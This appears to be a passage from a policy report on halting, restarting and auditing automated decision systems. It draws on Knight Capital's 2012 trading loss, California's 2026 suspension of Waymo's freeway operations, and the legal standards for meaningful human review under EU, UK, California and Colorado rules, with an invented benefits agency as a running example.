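### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Audits are far too slow for a system that can do damage in minutes. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million through such a system on 1 August 2012, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). The SEC, the US markets regulator, issued the order as part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

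Knight was installing new software on eight servers that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched on the old code, so when orders with this setting reached the missed server, the old code started running.

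The old code once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting, so the code now kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

Knight had time to prevent this before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about an error involving the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders.

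Knight also had no procedure for halting the system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began running the old code too. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, so even a well-trained person would probably have been too slow. Knight needed an automatic limit, and it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of the firm. The regulator mentions that Knight lacked a simple check comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it.

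The benefits agency can do something similar with its nightly refusals. There are normally about 80, so the software could hold every letter if there are more than 160. A recession might push refusals above that limit even when the software is working correctly, but an officer can release the letters once they have found the cause.

The failed fix also shows why going back to the previous version isn't automatically safe. If the agency has changed its claim form since that version was in use, the old document reader may misread the new form. Staff should disconnect a system first, then test the older version on current claims before they let it decide anything.

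### Waymo's freeway suspension

Regulators can also order partial halts. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways, but city service continued. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

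Three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

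New rules in April had given the DMV clear power to set such limits, including on a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather. The DMV can also revoke a permit over an imminent hazard, according to Inside Global Tech. Ending all driverless service over a fault in freeway construction zones would have been excessive if the cars were handling city streets well.

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, although the order applied only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas with freeway service, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The wider pause makes sense if the cars in those cities use similar software. The company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect evidence for a restart without relying on the software alone.

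Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. But an average over all roads is weak evidence of how the cars handle one rare situation, just as the agency's overall error rate of 2.2% is weak evidence of how often its refusals are wrong. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted by Sataua, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software, so past results may not reflect how the current cars perform.

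The halt could still increase injuries if passengers drive themselves on freeways instead and crash more often than Waymo's cars would have. Settling this would take separate crash rates for freeway trips, with and without construction zones.

### Stopping without fear of punishment

The EDPS checklist calls for operators to be able to halt an entire system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic problem. It matters that suspicion is enough, because many sensible halts turn out to be unnecessary.

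Suppose a reviewer suspects a fault in the day's refusals. Holding the refusals would cost the agency $2,000, and letting a real fault through would cost claimants $10,000. Halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 20%. A reviewer who halts at a 25% chance will find no fault three times out of four, but halting is still the right decision. If managers count those three halts as mistakes, reviewers will start waiting until they are sure.

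A promise not to punish people for halting a system is easy to break quietly, for example through a poor performance rating. The agency could exclude the time lost in a halt from reviewers' productivity figures, and have the head of appeals review any later disciplinary action against the person who ordered the halt. It should also thank people who order a halt over what turns out to be a false alarm.

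Managers also face pressure to keep a system running. A halt creates a backlog that their superiors notice the same day, while the harm from continuing is spread over claimants who may never complain. Robodebt ran for years after lawyers first questioned it. The agency can counter this pressure by making the halt automatic after a trigger, so that a manager has to justify continuing rather than stopping. Both heads would have to sign the reason for continuing and send it to someone outside the programme.

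Contracts can add to the pressure to keep a system running. If the agency pays its supplier for each decision, the supplier loses money during a halt and has a reason to argue against one. The contract should at least let the agency stop the software without a penalty and require the supplier to help find the cause of the problem.

### Rehearsing a halt

An untested stop button may not work, or may leave something running. The agency should practise halting the system on a quiet day and measure the time from the order to stop to the last outgoing letter. It should also check that Friday's payments still go out at the right amounts, and that staff can find the unfinished claims. It should hold one drill at night, when the system calculates entitlement.

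Rehearsals can also cause losses. Knight ran a disaster recovery test one weekend in October 2011, and on Monday one of its trading desks was still using the test data by mistake, which lost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Each drill therefore needs a final check that staff have removed the test data and restored the normal settings.

Knight responded by adding such a check and tightening the controls on that one system. According to the regulator, it didn't examine whether its other systems could send wrong orders, and ten months later one of them did. When a drill goes wrong, the agency should look for the same weakness elsewhere.

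### Conditions for restarting

The agency should write its restart conditions before the first halt, when nobody is under pressure to resume. For a fault in the software, reasonable conditions would be:

1. The team can explain the fault and reproduce it. The old version fails on the affected claims, and the new one gets them right.
2. The new version also works on claims of the same kind that the team didn't use while fixing it.
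3. Somebody has found out why the existing checks missed the fault, and has changed them.
4. The agency has a list of the people affected and a date for correcting their decisions.
5. The head of the system and the head of appeals both agree.

Waymo's case shows how hard it is to confirm that a fix has worked. Its cars drove into construction zones in May, which led to restrictions, corrective measures and a pause in freeway rides. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a June recall report that described more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the DMV found that its cars were still entering construction zones.

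The DMV now wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timeline, according to Potter, which is sensible because a deadline would reward waiting. But the DMV needs to define "reliably" as a maximum failure rate. By the formula for audit samples, Waymo's cars would have to pass 299 construction zones without an error to show with 95% confidence that they fail in fewer than 1 in 100. To show that they fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000, they would have to pass 2,995. The zones would also have to be as varied as those on real freeways.

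The agency should restart in stages as well. Reviewers could check the first small adjustments before they take effect, using Wald's test. The test accepts the system after 111 clean cases, with a 10% risk of accepting one that is wrong 3% of the time. After a serious fault, the agency might want to reduce that risk to 1%. The acceptance point then moves to ln(0.01 / 0.95) = −4.55, which takes 224 clean cases to reach, or about 37 hours of work. That is a reasonable amount of work for a restart that could affect 8,000 people a week.

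A restart can also overload reviewers. If the agency has held refusals for a week, 400 are waiting when the next 400 arrive, and clearing the backlog takes 200 extra hours. Fifteen reviewers together have about 60 hours a week to spare, so the agency would need three to four weeks to release the held refusals. It should continue provisional payments to the new claimants who are still waiting.

### Repairing earlier decisions

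A halt only prevents new errors. By the time an alarm goes off, the fault has usually affected many people, and the agency has to find out when it began. A cumulative-sum chart gives an estimate, which is the last time the score was at zero before it rose to the alarm level. The agency may then find a software update or a new policy document in the logs at about that date. It should also check some decisions from before the estimated date, in case the fault began earlier.

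With the threshold at 6.3 and a rise to 3%, the agency gets an alarm after about a week and a half. By then, the system will have made roughly 230 more wrong adjustments than usual. The audits will have found only about nine of these, so staff have to search for the rest by cause and recalculate the claims.

Paying back the missing money may not be enough. Some people will have paid late fees, and others will have missed the deadline for an appeal because they trusted the letter. The agency should reopen those appeals and give people a clear way to claim back the fees. If it has sent a wrong debt or income figure to another office, it should send the correction too, or the same error could reduce a different payment months later.

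## Showing that the oversight works

A judge, a regulator or a claimant's lawyer may have to decide whether an agency's reviewers check its decisions or only sign them. To do so, they need to know what the law expects of a reviewer, and they need records of how often reviewers find errors and how often they create new ones. A written procedure isn't enough, since Robodebt's staff could also override the system in theory.

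### Four legal tests

Human involvement has different consequences under different laws. In the UK and California, it takes a decision outside the special rules on automated decisions, so an organisation can gain a lot by overstating what its reviewers do. The EU's AI Act requires oversight, and a high-risk system that has it is still high-risk. In Colorado, evidence of independent review can take a tool outside the law, but where the law applies, people can ask for a human review of a decision that went against them.

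| Law | What it expects | Evidence that would help | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and have the competence, training, authority and support to do so | Training records, tests of the override and stop functions, logs | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
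| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful human involvement in taking the decision | Records of what the reviewer considered, and of decisions that changed as a result | 5 February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | A reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | Training records, logs of the documents opened, written reasons | 1 January 2027 |
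| Colorado's automated decision-making law | A trained reviewer with authority who considers primary evidence and doesn't default to the output | Timestamps, the evidence available, written reasons, proof of time and expertise | 1 January 2027 |

Only Colorado describes the evidence in any detail, so the entries for the other three are inferences from the wording of the tests.

Article 14 of the AI Act mostly concerns the company that builds a system, and Article 26 the organisation that uses it. Both were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. Under Article 14, overseers should stay aware of automation bias. A training certificate would be some evidence of that awareness, but weak evidence that they resist the bias, because the doctors misled by a language model in the trial described earlier had all completed 20 hours of AI training.

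In the UK, Article 22A requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling when they judge whether human involvement was meaningful. If it wasn't meaningful, Article 22C entitles people to information about the decision, a chance to put their case, human intervention and a way to contest the result. The statute doesn't specify how much time or evidence a reviewer needs. The ICO's guidance was still a draft in May 2026, so organisations should check for a final version before relying on the draft.

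Zweifel-Keegan sets out the three parts of California's test, all of which a reviewer has to meet. A recruiter who understands a score and is allowed to ignore it still fails if they look at nothing else. California's rules apply to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and don't cover public benefits. Colorado's law covers public benefits and non-profit organisations of any size.

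None of the four tests measures the share of errors the reviewer catches. A benefits officer could know the software well, read every document, have full authority to overturn a refusal, and still miss nine errors out of ten.

### What Colorado expects of a reviewer

Colorado's statute has the most detailed definition. According to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189*, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the tool's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data it takes in and the main factors behind its output.

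Business groups wanted looser rules. Crenshaw told the state in October that the draft rules went too far and that the statute only requires a trained person with authority to override. That summary leaves out the requirements to consider the primary evidence and not to default to the system's output. A reviewer who signs everything would fail both.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft sets out how reviews should work, though the final wording may differ. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and the organisation must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The reply to the consumer must give reasons specific to the evidence, so a general description of how the software works is not enough.

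The draft lets the reviewer choose the kind of review that could change the outcome. In one example, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a lease because of past violations, but the tenant has proof that they weren't at fault. The reviewer has to look at that proof, because rerunning the software would only repeat the mistake. In another, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer doesn't have to look further after confirming that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off.

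The shop's approach saves work when the cut-off is the only issue. But the shop would also uphold a refusal based on someone else's debts, unless the customer had noticed the error and asked for a correction. An outsider should therefore ask who chose the narrower check, and whether anything in the customer's request suggested that the wider check was needed.

The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. Reversal is a poor test on its own, because a reviewer can reverse a correct decision without reading the file, or review a correct decision carefully and confirm it.

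The rules the Attorney General adopted in November give an organisation 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to finish the review, according to Staney. AI "may not assist" in the review. This ban keeps the reviewer from repeating the software's mistake, but on a strict reading it would also bar a separate program that flags mismatched tax numbers, a program that might have helped someone like Ana Novak.

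People have a right to this review only where it is commercially reasonable. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules specify when a company can decline. In the August draft, the factors included the size and reversibility of the harm, the cost, and whether qualified reviewers were available. The draft put the burden of proof on the company and presumed that review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing.

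Employers who want to rebut the presumption of influence may struggle to show that the person deciding had enough time. Staney cites a survey in which 59% of people who use several AI systems said managing them had become a meaningful part of their job, but only 24% said it appeared in their job description or performance goals.

### Records of each review

For each review, the August draft requires a record of:

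- who the reviewer was, with their authority and training
- when the review took place
- what primary evidence the reviewer had, including anything the consumer sent
- what the reviewer could find out about the tool's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output, with a written justification.

The invented benefits agency should add the software version, the reviewer's caseload that day, and whether the reviewer recorded a view before seeing the software's answer. It should also save the case file as it looked at the time. If somebody later removes the wrong tax record from Novak's claim, an auditor who opens the live database will see no error in the file and won't understand why the software proposed a refusal.

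Colorado's law requires organisations to keep records for at least three years after a decision, according to PPC Land. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for system logs, which is too short for benefits claims. Under Robodebt, people had to explain periods up to five years back. An agency that can reopen a claim after five years should keep the evidence for at least that long.

### Seven measures, read together

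Individual records show what happened to one claimant. To judge the oversight as a whole, an outsider needs totals. These invented figures cover three months of refusals and terminations at the agency:

| Measure | Result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 156 of 260 (60%) | Seeded cases may be easier than real errors, or reviewers may recognise them |
| Correct decisions wrongly overturned, from a panel's recheck | 12 of 600 (2%) | The panel may go along with the reviewer |
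| Time per case | Median 28 minutes, 4% under five minutes | An open file may be unread |
| Overrides | 11%, between 8% and 13% for each reviewer | Good and bad reviewers can have the same rate |
| Backlog | 60 files, the oldest two days old | It shrinks when reviewers rush |
| Appeals upheld | 90 of 300 | Many people with a good case never appeal |
| Changes to the system | 9 causes reported, 6 fixed, 4 fixes confirmed by later audits | A long list of changes may not have reduced errors |

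It is easy to improve any one measure by letting another get worse. If a manager cuts the review time for each refusal from 30 minutes to 15, the weekly work falls from 200 hours to 100 and the backlog disappears. If the catch rate also falls from 60% to 40%, reviewers miss 12 more wrong refusals and terminations in a week with 60 wrong proposals. Someone reading a report that showed only the backlog would think the change had succeeded.

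An outsider can check some of an agency's figures against records kept for other purposes. If the agency reports 30 minutes of review for each of 400 files, its timesheets should show about 200 hours. If they show 80, the average review took at most 12 minutes.

Reviewers' override counts can differ by chance. If fifteen reviewers share 5,200 files equally over three months, each gets about 347 and, at an override rate of 11%, would overturn about 38. Chance would usually put the number between 27 and 49. Even if all fifteen judged cases identically, there would be about an even chance that at least one fell outside that range. A reviewer with 5 overrides, or 90, is worth talking to, unless that person gets an unusual mix of cases.

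The agency can also estimate the harm its reviewers prevent, which is closer to the purpose of oversight. Using the invented losses from earlier, £2,000 for a wrong refusal and £200 for a wrong overturn, we can calculate that 60 wrong proposals in a week would cost £120,000 without review. Reviewers who catch 36 of them and wrongly overturn 7 correct decisions reduce this to £49,400. The reviews cost £6,000, so the net saving is about £64,600 a week. This estimate depends on the panel knowing which decisions were wrong and on loss figures that people may dispute, but anyone who disagrees can change a figure and check whether the conclusion still holds.

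### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of decisions that reviewers change. It is cheap to collect and often the only figure an organisation publishes. In the earlier notation, with p for the error rate, c for the catch rate and w for the wrong-overturn rate,

override rate = p × c + (1 − p) × w

Very different reviewers can produce the same result. Two invented systems each make 1,000 decisions, of which 60 are wrong. At the first, reviewers read the files. At the second, they overturn every twentieth file without opening it. On average, this happens:

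| | Reviewers read the files | Every twentieth file overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 45 | 3 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 5 | 47 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 104 |

The first team removes two thirds of the errors, while the second leaves far more than there were before anyone reviewed anything.

VioGén, a Spanish police system, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported a partner or former partner for violence will be attacked again. The estimate influences how much protection she gets. A 2022 external audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reported that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, an override rate of about 5%. Officers could raise a score but not lower it, so the 95% may include cases where they thought the score was too high.

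The figure alone can't show whether officers were careless. If nearly all the scores were right, keeping 95% of them would be sensible. But combined with an independent estimate of the system's errors, an override rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors that officers caught. For instance, if 15% of scores were too low and officers raised 5% of all scores, they corrected at most a third of the low ones. They corrected fewer if some of the scores they raised had been right.

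Clerks in Poland's job centres changed just under 1% of the computer's profiles. A team could reach that rate by catching 90% of the errors in a system that is wrong 1% of the time and overturning one correct decision in a thousand, or by hardly checking the profiles at all. The complaints about lack of time and fear of supervisors make the second explanation more likely. Those complaints came from asking the job centres, not from the override statistics.

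The clerks' overrides didn't stop the Polish system either. The country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018 because the rules on profiling were in a ministerial regulation when they should have been in an act of parliament. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Some critics think that requiring human reviewers can do harm. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and others stress officials' discretion or call for meaningful human input. Green argues that most research finds people unable to do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems.

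The second step extends the argument from inattentive staff to the decision to adopt a tool. An agency that would never let a crude risk score decide who gets bail may buy one if a judge makes the final decision. The supplier can describe the score as mere advice. If the judge then follows it, the agency has adopted a tool it could not have defended on its own merits, and the supplier and the agency can both blame the judge when something goes wrong.

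Green proposes that agencies justify a system before they use it. In the first stage, the agency explains in writing why the decision should involve an algorithm, and gives evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. In the second, the agency publishes this justification, which the public must review and approve before the agency can use the system. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is poorly suited to the decision would fail at the first stage, even if the agency promised human review.

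The benefits agency could produce much of that evidence before launch. It could run the software for a few weeks without letting it affect payments, plant errors among the proposals that reviewers check, and publish how many they caught. The main difficulty comes after launch, because the software, the policies and the reviewers all change. The approval terms would need to specify which changes require new approval. Otherwise, the agency might need a public vote even for a minor fix to how the software reads payslips.

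Approval also takes time, and the delay does harm if the software is better than what it replaces. Green accepts that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than officials in some settings, and doesn't want to ban them. A slow process is easier to justify for decisions such as terminating a benefit than for adjustments of a few dollars.

Most of the criticism that people can't oversee algorithms doesn't apply to random audits, statistical alarms or the power to halt a system, because these don't depend on a single reviewer noticing an error. Green's definition covers only a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular output. The evidence on individual reviewers is also less uniform than Green suggests. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI.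 Still, the Joint Research Centre's experiment is close to what Green fears, because professionals who were free to overrule a biased model didn't remove its bias.

The anthropologist Elish made a related criticism in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the people behind it. Examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

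Records can clarify or obscure who is responsible for a poor review, so they should include the reviewer's caseload. The list in Colorado's August draft requires the reviewer's name and a written justification, but not the number of other files the reviewer had to finish. If a reviewer approved Novak's refusal in three minutes, that record would make the reviewer look negligent. If it also showed that a manager had assigned the reviewer 90 files that day, the manager would look responsible.

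In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, for guidance by the end of the year on accountability for harm from AI and on the assurance expected of senior managers. A manager who is accountable for harm has a reason to find out what share of errors reviewers actually catch, but may also prefer not to have a poor result on record.

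*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, by the legal scholar Laux, assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. It borrows from democratic theory, where constitutions divide power because officials can't always be trusted with it. Laux also distinguishes oversight in which a person helps make a decision from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards, since the two can fail in different ways and need different remedies.

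At the agency, this would favour arrangements such as reviewers who don't report to the head of the system, two people for the most serious decisions, and reasons that a tribunal can examine. One objection is that every check needs another check. Seeded cases test the reviewers, a panel tests the seeded cases, and somebody has to test the panel. The agency can stop adding layers when the burden of another would outweigh the harm it prevents, but it shouldn't make that judgement alone.

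### What an independent audit adds

An agency that measures its own errors has an interest in finding few. US states review their own cases in SNAP, the food-benefit program, and federal staff recheck some of them. States could once earn bonuses for low error rates. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle US Justice Department allegations that they had biased these reviews to report fewer errors. The federal government had not published a national error rate for 2015 because it didn't trust the states' data. The random sampling was well designed, but it couldn't stop people from influencing what happened to a case after it was selected.

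An independent auditor should therefore choose the cases. At the benefits agency, the auditor would draw them from the complete list of claims, including those that closed automatically because a document was missing. The auditor could then:

- decide some of the claims again from the original documents, without seeing the earlier verdicts
- plant a few seeded cases that the agency's managers don't know about
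- follow one reviewer's reported concern to the change it caused, or to the desk where it stopped
- interview reviewers without their managers present
- order a test halt and see whether the letters stop.

The auditor can recheck the panel's work in about 50 hours by taking 299 randomly chosen adjustments that the panel passed and deciding each one again, at ten minutes each. If none are wrong, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the adjustments the panel passed contain an error the auditor could have found.

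What an audit can show depends heavily on the auditor's access. Eticas had no access to VioGén's data, so it studied the system from the outside, using public information and interviews. It could report that officers rarely changed the scores, but it couldn't reassess a random sample of cases to find out how often they should have. A law or contract that requires an audit should give the auditor access to the logs, the case files and the staff.

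An auditor whom the agency hires and can decline to rehire has some of the same incentives as the agency's own managers. It would be safer for the appeals body or a legislature to appoint the auditor and publish the results. The results should include the date and the software version, since an audit of last spring's document reader is weak evidence about its replacement.
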